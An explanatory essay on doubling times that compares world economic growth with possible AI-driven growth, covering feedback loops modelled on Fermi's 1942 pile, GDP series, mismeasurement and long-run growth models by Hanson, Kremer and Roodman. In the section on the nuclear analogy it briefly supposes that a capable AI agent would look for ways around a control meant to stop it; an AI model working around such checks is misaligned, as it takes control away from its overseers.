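# Doubling times of human progress and of AI-driven progress

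## Doubling times, feedback loops and criticality

The doubling time of a quantity is how long it would take to double at its current growth rate. Economists often apply the measure to gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. In recent decades, gross world product has doubled about every 20 to 25 years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a debate about how suddenly AI might change the economy, uses the round figure of 25. This growth feeds itself. People invent tools and methods that let more people live, study and do research, and the larger and better-equipped population invents more.

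AI systems might one day do much of the work in that loop, including the research, and the loop's output might then double much faster. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". More recently, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

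That claim is about technology. The rates at which AI systems improve, technology in general improves and the world economy grows are easy to confuse, but each has its own doubling time. For example, a company could halve the cost of running its AI models every year while world output kept growing at 3%.

### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^t times as large after t years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for t gives

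doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years |
| 2% | 35 years |
| 3% | 23 years |
| 3.5% | 20 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

A common shortcut for estimating doubling time is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate. It works well at the rates economists usually deal with but underestimates doubling times at high rates. It gives 2.3 years for 30% growth, and about eight months for 100% growth, which actually takes a year to double. The table includes a 30% row because writers on AI and growth often call anything above that rate "explosive growth".

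Economies with different doubling times quickly diverge in size. After a decade, an economy that doubles every 25 years is 32% bigger, while one that doubles every year is about a thousand times bigger.

A doubling time also requires a quantity that can sensibly be doubled. Output in constant prices qualifies, but intelligence is harder to measure this way. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses chess to show the difficulty in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Researchers usually rate chess programs in Elo points, and on that scale the programs have improved roughly linearly. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of beating a given opponent, and about 120 extra points double those odds. The same programs have therefore improved exponentially on the more basic measure, and the game results don't determine which measure is right. A claim that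 AI capability doubles every so many months is incomplete unless it includes the scale used.

### The first nuclear pile

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a very simple one, the nuclear pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a neutron hits a uranium atom, the atom may split and release more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron leads. Adding bricks raises k, because a neutron then has more chances to hit a uranium atom before it escapes. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, lower k.

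With k below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the chain dies out. One starting neutron leads to k more, then k², then k³, for a total of 1/(1 − k), which is two neutrons if k is 0.5, ten if k is 0.9, and a hundred if k is 0.99. A few uranium atoms are always splitting spontaneously, so the pile always has starting neutrons, and as the team drew out a cadmium rod in six-inch steps, the neutron count rose each time and then levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It did. With k at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, after fourteen doublings, or an increase by a factor of about 16,000.

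In research, k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. Criticality is the state in which k exceeds 1. If better AI tools make a laboratory 10% more productive, and the extra productivity yields a further 5%, then another 2.5%, and so on, k is 0.5 and the total gain levels off at about 20%. If human researchers kept supplying new improvements, they would get twice the value from each one, but progress would stop when they stopped.

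*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* considers this sort of outcome possible for AI because further improvements will probably take more effort as systems get better. Yudkowsky describes an extreme version, the "intelligence fizzle", in which an amount of work w improves an AI system only by log(w), reinvesting the gain yields log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round gives 6.908, the second gives 6.915, and the third adds only about one part in a million. The argument depends entirely on the logarithm, though, and Yudkowsky also gives the case against it. If each gain in intelligence took exponentially more effort than the last, one might expect the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans to have taken ten times as long as the step before it, but in his account of human evolution, which he admits is very simplified, it did not.

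Researchers disagree about whether AI still has a threshold of this kind ahead of it. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers "probably", and explains why smooth inputs are little reason to expect smooth progress. Adding a little more uranium can move k from just under 1 to just over, and a reaction that would have petered out then runs away, even though nothing special happens to the uranium itself at that point.

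### Generation time

Criticality determines whether a loop sustains itself. Its speed depends also on the generation time T, the time it takes to go once around. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and chain reactions; in a human population, as Ord notes, it is the mean age of parents at the birth of each of their children. If every round multiplies a quantity by k and takes a time T, then

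doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln k

(An improvement lasts, whereas a neutron disappears when it splits an atom. But while k stays above 1 the latest rounds come to outweigh the earlier ones, so the accumulated total ends up growing by the same factor k per round.)

If each round of a loop doubles the result (k = 2) but lasts thirty years, roughly the time it takes to raise and train a new generation of people, the doubling time is thirty years. If each round adds only 10% (k = 1.1) but lasts one month, the doubling time is a little over seven months. Both loops are past criticality, but the one with weaker feedback doubles about fifty times as fast.

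In the Chicago pile, one can hold k fixed and change only T. About 99.4% of the neutrons from a splitting uranium atom are prompt, meaning they come out at once. The other 0.6% come out later, as fragments of the atom break down. Counting prompt neutrons alone, the pile had a k of 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow without waiting for the later ones. Yudkowsky writes that with the same k of 1.0006 from prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times as fast as it did.

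The difference comes from the average length of a round. By the formula, a doubling at k = 1.0006 takes about 1,155 rounds, so a round lasts a tenth of a second if the doubling time is two minutes, and less than a ten-thousandth of a second if the doubling time is a tenth of a second. A small minority of late neutrons determines how fast the whole reaction grows. If 0.6% of neutrons arrive about 17 seconds late and the rest arrive almost immediately, the average delay is a tenth of a second.

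Yudkowsky applies the distinction to AI. His "prompt critical" system can reinvest its gains quickly, by rewriting its own software or getting access to more servers, without waiting for new chip factories. If the loop needs new factories to reach k = 1, it runs at roughly the pace of factory construction, however fast the software part is.

The candidate loops differ enormously in how long they take. In Ord's examples, a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet technology that prints advanced chips takes decades, a better design of pretraining (the first long stage of training a model) takes months, and a better scaffold (the software around a model that organises its work) takes seconds. He doubts that the quickest loops could drive growth far by themselves, since a fixed model will soon run out of ways to improve its own scaffold. *The Industrial Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation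 that studies the transition to advanced AI, says that the loop in which robots build robots has a longer lag than the one in which AI systems build better AI systems.

k and T cannot be determined separately from growth figures alone. In Ord's simplest case, a loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two. Yudkowsky metaphorically puts the k of the world economy at slightly more than 1, because growth has stayed roughly exponential for decades. That is right if rounds are short. For an economy that doubles every 25 years, one-year rounds give a k of 1.028, but thirty-year rounds give a k of 2.3, the same figure Yudkowsky offers for a nuclear explosion. So a k barely above 1 does not guarantee slow growth. Yudkowsky's scenario for AI with k just above 1, the "intelligence combustion", draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted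 that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

### How far the analogy goes

Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to AI, and he names some differences. Unlike a heap of bricks, which will not try to push the cadmium rod back out, a capable agent with a goal looks for ways around an obstacle. Fermi also understood his pile well enough to calculate that it would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and he had the rods in place before his team laid the 57th. Simply extending the graph of past neutron counts would have given him no warning. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much harder or easier it gets to improve an AI system, which is a reason for caution about extending AI trends in either direction.

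Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes two events that people sometimes mix up when they infer from nuclear history that AI will arrive as abruptly as the atomic bomb did. The pile analogy concerns the chain reaction in a single pile, which goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds material. The bomb was a jump in the power of explosives over the history of the technology. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT; by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as potent.

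Grace argues that critical mass explains very little of that jump, since older explosives also relied on chain reactions. She attributes it to the move from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources with very different scales and nothing in between, and she sees no obvious counterpart to this in AI. Without a critical mass, weaker bombs might have filled the gap, but progress would still have been abrupt. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation, and even if nuclear weapons had grown steadily in power over those years, that growth would have equaled about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Her correction doesn't affect the argument from feedback loops itself, but it removes a historical precedent that seems to support it.

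### Steady and accelerating growth

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant. *Why AI may not foom* uses the simplest model of a self-improving system, in which the system improves at a rate s times its current level, like money earning interest in a bank account. The doubling time is then ln 2 / s, where s is ln k / T in terms of the loop. The main question is whether s gives a doubling time of minutes or of years.

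Exponential growth can look sudden even though its doubling time never changes. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* gives the example of bacteria that double every hour. They take a day or two to become visible, then only hours to coat the dish. They cover half the dish one hour before they fill it, and about a thousandth of it ten hours before. An observer who sees nothing for a day and then a full dish has not seen acceleration in the relevant sense, because the doubling time was one hour throughout.

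Growth accelerates when the doubling time itself shrinks. The stronger claims about AI depend on acceleration. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, such a claim requires a named quantity, accelerated growth in it, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. A loop accelerates if its own output raises k or cuts T. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to get that far, since something would stop it first. Accelerating growth also doesn't always reach infinity in a finite time, even in theory. For example, if a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month,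 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, its doubling time would fall from 7.3 months to 3.8 and then 2.6, but the measure would remain finite at every date.

Ord thinks a mixture is quite plausible, in which progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. That time eventually stops falling because some steps take a minimum amount of time, and progress settles into a second exponential at machine speed until it nears some upper limit. The acceleration could be brief, and the second exponential could still be very fast. If AI merely ran the human trajectory at ten times the speed, a quantity that now doubles every 25 years would double every two and a half, or grow 32% a year.

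## Where the figure of about twenty years comes from

Worldometer's *Global Real GDP* reproduces the World Bank's figures for gross world product, which are in 2015 dollars to remove inflation. Gross world product was $12.1 trillion in 1962, roughly doubled to $24.0 trillion by 1977, and doubled again to $48.4 trillion by 2000. In 2023 it was $93.3 trillion, or 1.93 times the 2000 level. Based on the growth rates for 2024 and 2025 in the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), it passed twice the 2000 level in 2025.

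Output grows faster in the headline series of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). DBnomics' *World*, a copy of that series, lists growth rates from 1980, which compound to a doubling of output by 2002. Adding the later rates from the *Statistical Appendix* gives a second doubling by 2022.

| How the countries are added up | Period | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | 1962 to 1977 | 15 years |
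| Market exchange rates | 1977 to 2000 | 23 years |
| Market exchange rates | 2000 to 2025 | 25 years |
| Purchasing power | 1980 to 2002 | 22 years |
| Purchasing power | 2002 to 2022 | 20 years |

The two series differ in how they convert national currencies. At market exchange rates, a haircut in India adds much less to world output than the same haircut in Switzerland, because it costs fewer dollars. Purchasing-power rates are meant to value the same goods and services equally everywhere, which gives more weight to countries with low prices. These are mostly poorer countries, which have grown faster. The IMF puts world output in 2025 at $118 trillion at market exchange rates and $210 trillion at purchasing-power rates.

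Between 2008 and 2017, emerging and developing economies grew by an average of 5.0% a year and advanced economies by 1.3%. World growth therefore averaged 3.3% at purchasing-power rates, which doubles output in 21 years, but only 2.4% at market rates, which doubles it in 29. The World Bank's market-rate series gives 2.7% for the same years, or 26 years to double. This figure is probably higher because the World Bank uses fixed 2015 prices and exchange rates, which give China's fast growth a large weight throughout.

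The choice of period matters at least as much. In the World Bank series, output grew by 5.3% a year from 1962 to 1973, a rate that doubles it in 13 years. It grew by 3.0% a year over the next fifty years, which gives a doubling time of 23 years, and by 2.6% a year from 2007 to 2023, which gives 27 years. Single years are nearly useless for estimating a doubling time. At the 1982 growth rate, output would take 193 years to double. Output shrank in 2020, so that year has no doubling time. At the IMF's growth rate for 2021, when economies reopened after the first year of the pandemic, output would double in 11 years.

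The most recent figures are in the usual range. According to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the IMF's October outlook puts world growth at 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, which gives doubling times of 20, 23 and 21 years. Those figures are based on purchasing power; at market exchange rates, the IMF's April tables had growth of 2.6% for 2026 and 2.4% for 2031, which would mean doubling times of 27 and 29 years.

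AI already affects these numbers a little. IMF economists think the boom in AI investment is offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil and gas, so the 2026 figure doesn't show how fast the economy would grow without AI. But much of that effect comes from spending on chips and other equipment, rather than from AI systems doing research or replacing workers.

"About twenty years" therefore fairly describes the doubling time of world output at purchasing-power rates since 2002. The figure of 25 years in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* is closer to the market-rate series. Neither figure is fixed over time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, finds in *Historical economic growth trends* that growth over the last half-century has fallen well behind the accelerating trend of earlier centuries.

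### Output per person and productivity

Between 2000 and 2023, world population grew by about 1.2% a year and output at market rates by 2.9%, so population growth accounted for roughly two fifths of the growth in output. Output per person is a better measure of how fast average living standards double.

*Constant GDP per capita for the World*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, gives the World Bank's figures for output per person from 1960 to 2024. Output per person took 37 years to double from its 1960 level. The most recent doubling took between 41 and 45 years. The range is wide because output per person barely changed between 1979 and 1983, so the 2024 level was about twice that of either year. Purchasing-power rates would again give a shorter doubling time. World growth of 3.4% in 2025, less population growth of about 0.9%, implies a doubling time of a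 little under thirty years.

The slower baselines look like this:

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output per person, market rates | 2000 to 2024 | 1.7% | about 40 years |
| Output per person, advanced economies | 2008 to 2025 | 1.05% | about 66 years |
| Total factor productivity, US business | since 1987 | a little under 1% | about 80 years |

The second row compounds the IMF's growth rates, and growth looks slow because the period includes both the financial crisis and the pandemic. The IMF's average for 2008 to 2017 alone was 0.8%, a doubling time of 87 years. Its figure for 2025 was 1.6%, a doubling time of 44 years. The doubling time for the rich countries therefore depends heavily on which years are included.

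Growth in the richest countries is still the better guide to how fast people develop new technology, because those countries have nobody to copy. A poor country can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere. In 2025, output per person in emerging and developing economies grew by 3.4%, fast enough to double in 21 years, but a good part of that growth came from catching up.

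To measure technology more closely, economists usually use total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. In growth accounting, they calculate its growth by multiplying the growth of labour by labour's share of income and the growth of capital by capital's share, then subtracting both from the growth of output.

Suppose output and capital both grow by 3% a year and labour by 1.2%, and that labour earns two thirds of income. Labour then contributes 0.8 percentage points of growth and capital contributes 1 point, leaving 1.2 points for total factor productivity. Output doubles every 23 years, but total factor productivity takes 58 years to double, because more than half of the growth comes from additional workers and machines.

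The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does this calculation for American business, and its figure has averaged a little under 1% a year since 1987. The figure is only a rough measure of technology, because the remainder also reflects changes in how well firms are run, shifts of workers between good and bad firms, and errors in the other numbers.

A doubling of total factor productivity is also a larger change than a doubling of output per worker, because higher productivity makes investment more worthwhile and leads firms to build more capital. In the example above, output per worker grows by about 1.8% a year, one and a half times as fast as productivity, so it rises by a factor of about 2.8 by the time productivity has doubled.

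### Technologies that doubled much faster

Human researchers have improved some technologies much faster than any of these rates. The most famous example is the computer chip. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1975 that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years, and it roughly did. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple's M1 chip had about 16 billion in 2020, which is one doubling every 2.2 years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* uses a slightly shorter doubling time of a year and a half for transistor density, and points out that the rate depends on how much effort people put into the problem.

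Solar power has improved more slowly than chips but far faster than the economy has grown. The International Renewable Energy Agency puts the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at $0.46 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $0.044 in 2023. The amount of solar electricity a dollar could buy therefore doubled about every four years.

Genome sequencing is a more extreme example. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome at the centres it funded. The cost fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, halving every 14 months on average. The fall was very uneven, and much of it happened in the few years after 2007, when laboratories switched to a new generation of machines.

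An economy can take 20 or 25 years to double even when several of its technologies grow much faster, because an industry contributes to overall growth in proportion to its share of spending. If 1% of spending goes on a product whose output doubles every two years, the product adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the economy's annual growth. Its share also often shrinks as it gets cheaper, because people don't want unlimited amounts of it.

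In a simple model, an economy produces only computing and haircuts, with half of the workers in each industry. People always want one unit of computing with each haircut. Productivity in computing doubles every two years, but hairdressers never get faster.

After the first doubling, the computing industry needs half as many workers per unit, so some of them become hairdressers, and total output rises by a third. After ten years, computing is 32 times as productive, but only 3% of workers are still in it, and the economy has grown by 94%. If computing needed no workers at all, everyone would cut hair, and output would still be only twice what it was at the start. Economists often call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

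The fixed one-to-one ratio is an extreme assumption. If people buy much more of a product when its price falls, the industry's share of spending can rise, and it can speed up growth in the whole economy for a while. Spending on computing did rise for long periods. The effect depends on how easily people can substitute the cheap product for expensive ones, and even a large number of cheap chips is a poor substitute for a haircut.

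The way statisticians weight prices has the same effect. At the 2001 price, sequencing a million genomes would count as $95 trillion of output, close to what the world produces in a year. At the 2022 price, it would count as about $500 million. Using the old price forever would make sequencing seem to drive the world economy, when it has only become much cheaper. The World Bank warns in its notes on the data, which Our World in Data publishes with the series, that price weights from an old base year become less and less relevant. The World Bank also rescales its series to a new base year from time to time, and growth rates from editions with different base years are not comparable.

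### How wrong could the output figures be?

The fast technologies raise a more serious worry that official statistics may miss a lot of the improvement in people's lives. If output really doubled every ten years, twenty years would be the wrong baseline for comparisons with AI.

The World Bank admits to several problems in measuring real growth. To measure it properly, a statistician needs to know how much of each thing an industry produced, at constant prices, and how much it used up in the process. Statisticians often have no good way to measure the output of services such as schools and government offices, so they estimate it from wages or the number of employees. If the same staff get better at their work, the estimate doesn't change. Quality improvements in products cause a similar error. When a new phone is better than last year's but costs the same, and the price index misses the improvement,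 measured growth is too low and measured inflation too high.

New goods are harder still, because they have no earlier price to compare with. AI Impacts notes that its historical figures don't adjust for the growing diversity of goods. It uses a version called "ex-Nordhaus", after the economist William Nordhaus, who in the 1990s made the best-known case that such adjustments could be large. He tracked the price of light itself, instead of the price of candles, lamps and bulbs, and found that conventional price indexes had overstated its rise by a factor of roughly a thousand over two centuries, or about 3.5% a year.

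An error of this size across the whole economy would be enough to cut the doubling time from twenty years to ten. Statisticians would have to be missing 3.7 percentage points of growth every year, so that measured growth of 3.5% was really 7.2%. But light is about the most favourable example one could pick, because it went from candles to electric bulbs. Most spending goes on things like food, housing and personal services, which have improved much less.

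Estimates for broad spending are much smaller. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin told the US Senate that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, and it attributed a little over half of this to new products and quality change. Statisticians have since fixed some of the rest. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the way statisticians treat products that disappear because a competitor has replaced them with something better hid about half a percentage point of US growth a year.

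Free digital services may account for some of the missing growth, because they have many users and almost no price. Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. In 2019 they estimated that counting Facebook's benefits would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points to annual US growth. A dozen services of that value could together add a full point, but few others have reached nearly as many people.

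Leaving out home production has the opposite effect, making official growth look faster. Official output includes restaurant meals and nursery care but not the cooking and childcare that families do for themselves. When people move from unpaid work at home into paid jobs, some of the measured growth is only a shift from uncounted to counted work. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has estimated that including household work would have raised American output by a little under 40% in 1965 but by only about a quarter in 2010. Growth over those 45 years would have been about 0.2 percentage points a year slower than in the official figures.

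Unrecorded business is a big problem for measuring the size of poor economies, but it matters less for doubling times. If street trade is always a fifth of the economy, leaving it out lowers measured output but doesn't change the growth rate. It distorts measured growth only when the unrecorded share changes, for example when traders register their businesses and start to appear in the statistics.

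Adding the Boskin commission's full 1.1 points to world growth of 3.5% gives 4.6%, which means a doubling time of about 15 years. This adjustment is probably too large, since it applies an old American figure to every country and ignores later fixes. A doubling time of 10 years would require an error more than three times as large. So I think the true doubling time could plausibly be about 15 years instead of 20, but is unlikely to be 10.

 

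The slower baselines are much less certain because the same correction of 1.1 percentage points is larger than their growth rates. Output per person in advanced economies grew by 1.05% a year from 2008 to 2025, and the correction would cut its doubling time from 66 years to 33. It would cut the doubling time of US total factor productivity from about 80 years to about 35.

### Choosing a baseline

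Forecasts of explosive growth are about total world output, so they should be compared with the headline series, in which output doubles every 20 to 25 years. If output grew 30% a year, it would double every 2.6 years, eight to ten times as fast. Total output is also the natural choice if AI systems mainly add workers, because the historical figure includes growth from a rising population. Claims about how quickly people would become richer should be compared with world output per person, which doubles every 30 to 45 years.

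Claims about technology need a slower baseline, because total factor productivity grows by only about 0.9% a year. It is the closest economic measure of the technological development that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts AI will compress. At that rate, productivity multiplies by about 2.5 in a century. If AI compressed that century into ten years, productivity would grow by about 9% a year and double in a little under eight years. On the assumptions of the growth-accounting example, output per worker would then grow by about 14% a year, which is far above historical rates but less than half the rate that counts as explosive.

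The rate at which AI systems improve should be compared with the rates for chips and genome sequencing. If the cost of running a model of a given quality halves every year, that is about twice as fast as Moore's law and only slightly faster than sequencing improved over two decades. Comparing it with the world economy, which doubles every 25 years, would exaggerate the difference between AI and human progress. AI would look 25 times as fast, but most of that gap already existed between human-made chips and the economy.

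## Why the human doubling time fell for millennia and then stopped falling

By historical standards, 20 to 25 years is an extremely short time for the world economy to double. Doubling took about 1,000 years in the first millennium AD and roughly 200,000 years among foragers. The doubling time fell, with interruptions, until about 1970 and has risen a little since then.

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so the long record is a reconstruction. Most writers use the one by the economic historian Brad DeLong. DeLong (1998) multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. The population estimates run from about 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1 and 6 billion in the 1990s. For the period since 1820, he used the economist Angus Maddison's income figures. For earlier times, he inferred income from how fast population was growing,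 which works tolerably well when nearly everyone lives close to subsistence.

*Hyperbolic growth*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists the doublings since the year 1 from a later edition of DeLong's series. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) estimates average doubling times for the two older eras.

| Period | Time for world output to double |
|---|---|
| Foragers, from 2 million BC | about 224,000 years |
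| Farmers, from about 4900 BC | about 900 years |
| Year 1 to 1000 | 1,000 years |
| 1000 to 1570 | 600 years |
| 1570 to 1765 | 200 years |
| 1765 to 1860 | 100 years |
| 1860 to 1900 | 40 years |
| 1900 to 1940 | 40 years |
| 1940 to 1960 | 20 years |
| 1960 to 1975 | 15 years |
| 1975 to 1995 | 20 years |

Hanson sees a few long eras in this record, each with its own steady growth rate, while other economists see a single acceleration lasting thousands of years. Both have used their interpretations to forecast much faster growth this century.

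### Separate growth modes

In Hanson's model, the economy speeds up when a faster-growing activity becomes large enough to dominate it. Farming populations had been growing at their own rate for several thousand years before they made up most of the world economy, and world growth sped up only then. He finds a similar overlap before the industrial era. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Hanson tentatively suggests that the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists sets the industrial mode apart.

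To fit the modes to the data, he combines an older mode x with a newer mode y by the formula

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the two economies add up. If a is very large, the economy jumps to whichever mode is bigger, and if a is close to 0, the change is very gradual. His best fit has a = 2.4 for the move from foraging to farming and a = 0.094 for the move to industry. These values make some sense, because foragers and farmers competed for the same land, so one way of life replaced the other. In the move to industry, better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology often helped farmers.

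The fitted doubling times are 224,000 years for foraging, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Farming was about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson also notes that in the fossil record the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, roughly 150 times as slowly as the forager economy grew. If a new mode brought another speed-up of this size, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A plain sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well, but with that fit the same method gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson's December 2000 revision suggests a doubling time measured in days, and in a later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects the economy to double every month or faster.

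The date of the next transition is even less certain. If the industrial mode brought as many doublings of output as farming or foraging did, a new mode should have arrived by 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give 2067, 2075 or 2120. When Hanson refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. He concludes that his estimates of timing are less reliable than his estimates of speed.

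The estimates of speed also look shaky now. They rest on three ratios, one of which compares human economies with animal brains, and Hanson admits that brain growth is not directly comparable with economic growth. In his preferred model, industry overtakes the older economy in 2020, when growth should be halfway between the rates of the two modes, or about 5.5% a year. Output would then double in 12 or 13 years, but the most recent doubling took 20 years, even measured at purchasing-power rates. If 20 years is the true doubling time of the industrial mode, industry was only about 45 times as fast as farming, and the next mode would double output every one to five months. That would still be extremely fast, but changing this one number makes the predicted doubling times roughly three to ten times as long.

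### One accelerating curve

A single curve can produce the whole record if growth depends on the size of the economy. The simplest version is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is output or population and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, every doubling of y also doubles the growth rate, which halves the doubling time. For any B above 0 the doublings keep getting shorter, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

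In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population data and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Michael Kremer, who later gave an economic explanation for their curve, said they were presumably joking. World population is now a little over 8 billion and grows by about 0.9% a year.

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) tested the curve on population rather than output, on the theory that until recently better technology mostly led to more people rather than richer people. His figures imply that population took about 230,000 years to double after 1 million BC, 1,200 years after the year 1, 280 years after 1500 and 34 years in the 1960s. When he regressed the growth rate on the level of population, each additional billion people was associated with about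 half a percentage point more growth a year, and the line passed almost exactly through zero, as it should if B is 1. Dropping the data from before 200 BC barely changed the result. But at today's population, the same line predicts growth of more than 4% a year, over four times the actual rate.

Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with each other for thousands of years after the last ice age, such as the Old World, the Americas and Australia. The larger regions, which could support more people at the start, had faster technological change and population growth. The comparison covers only a few regions, but it depends much less on guesses about how fast the ancient world grew.

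Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a curve of this kind to world output since 10,000 BC. His model includes random shocks with lasting effects, so an epidemic in one century affects growth in the next. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A looser analysis of DeLong's data by AI Impacts corresponds to a B between 0.5 and 0.75.

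With B at 0.55, each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 14, then 9, and infinitely many take about 63 years in total. The median date at which Roodman's model reaches infinite output is 2047. His colleague Tom Davidson says in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance that growth will reach 30% a year by 2043. Roodman points out that infinite output would violate the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries, and thinks it could either grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

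Recent growth is a problem for this model too. Leaving aside the random shocks, a curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies that the economy was already growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate.

### How much the ancient data can show

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the early figures are too poor to support the single curve. As far as he can tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The datasets also overlap heavily. According to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Maddison drew heavily on a book by the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for his figures before 1500.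 Kremer took most of his population series from McEvedy and Jones, and DeLong took his from Kremer. The agreement among these sources is therefore little evidence that their figures are accurate.

An error in the population estimate for the year 1 could make slowing growth look like acceleration. With 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, population doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and about every 1,135 years after it, so growth appears to have accelerated. But if there were really 255 million people in the year 1, 50% more than the standard estimate, the doubling time rose from about 1,670 years to about 2,030 years, which means growth slowed.

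Garfinkel also looked at archaeological datasets, including some that use radiocarbon dates to track population, and found that the best-grounded ones at least weakly conflict with a smooth acceleration. He thinks growth may have sped up just once, in the centuries around the industrial revolution. In that case, the earlier record provides little evidence about whether growth will speed up again.

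Christiano accepted in reply that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably useless for judging acceleration, but thought this removed only one data point. He noted that growth was presumably slower before farming than after it, and that growth since 1500, for which the data are much better, sped up over several centuries. He argued that three separate exponentials fit the period since 1500 terribly and need more parameters than a single curve. Hanson's version fits better because it allows a slow transition to industry, but that requires another parameter. Christiano also distrusted the radiocarbon figures, because changes in how people live affect what they leave behind.

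In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any B above 0 leads to the same explosion. But he conceded that growth may well have accelerated in bursts. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as it was in 1820. He also thought there was a significant chance that all the bursts were in the past.

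Holden Karnofsky has used the accelerating curve to argue that this century could be the most important in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, he says that if Garfinkel were right, he would keep his conclusions but hold them less firmly, because a series of growth modes could still be followed by a faster one. He grants that there is no strong reason for such modes to follow a regular pattern.

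Growth accelerated enormously between about 1500 and the 1960s and then stopped accelerating. I put most weight on this part of the record because nobody in this dispute contests it. A reader of *Hyperbolic growth* pointed out how unusual the change is. Three doublings of world output had practically always brought faster growth, but over the three doublings since 1965 the growth rate has fallen from about 6% to 3.5% a year. Curve fitting can't explain the change, so it helps to look at what drove the acceleration.

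### People, ideas and output

The usual explanation is a feedback loop between people, ideas and output. Inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it, and a better plough helps each farmer as much when a million use it as when a thousand do. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them once they spread.

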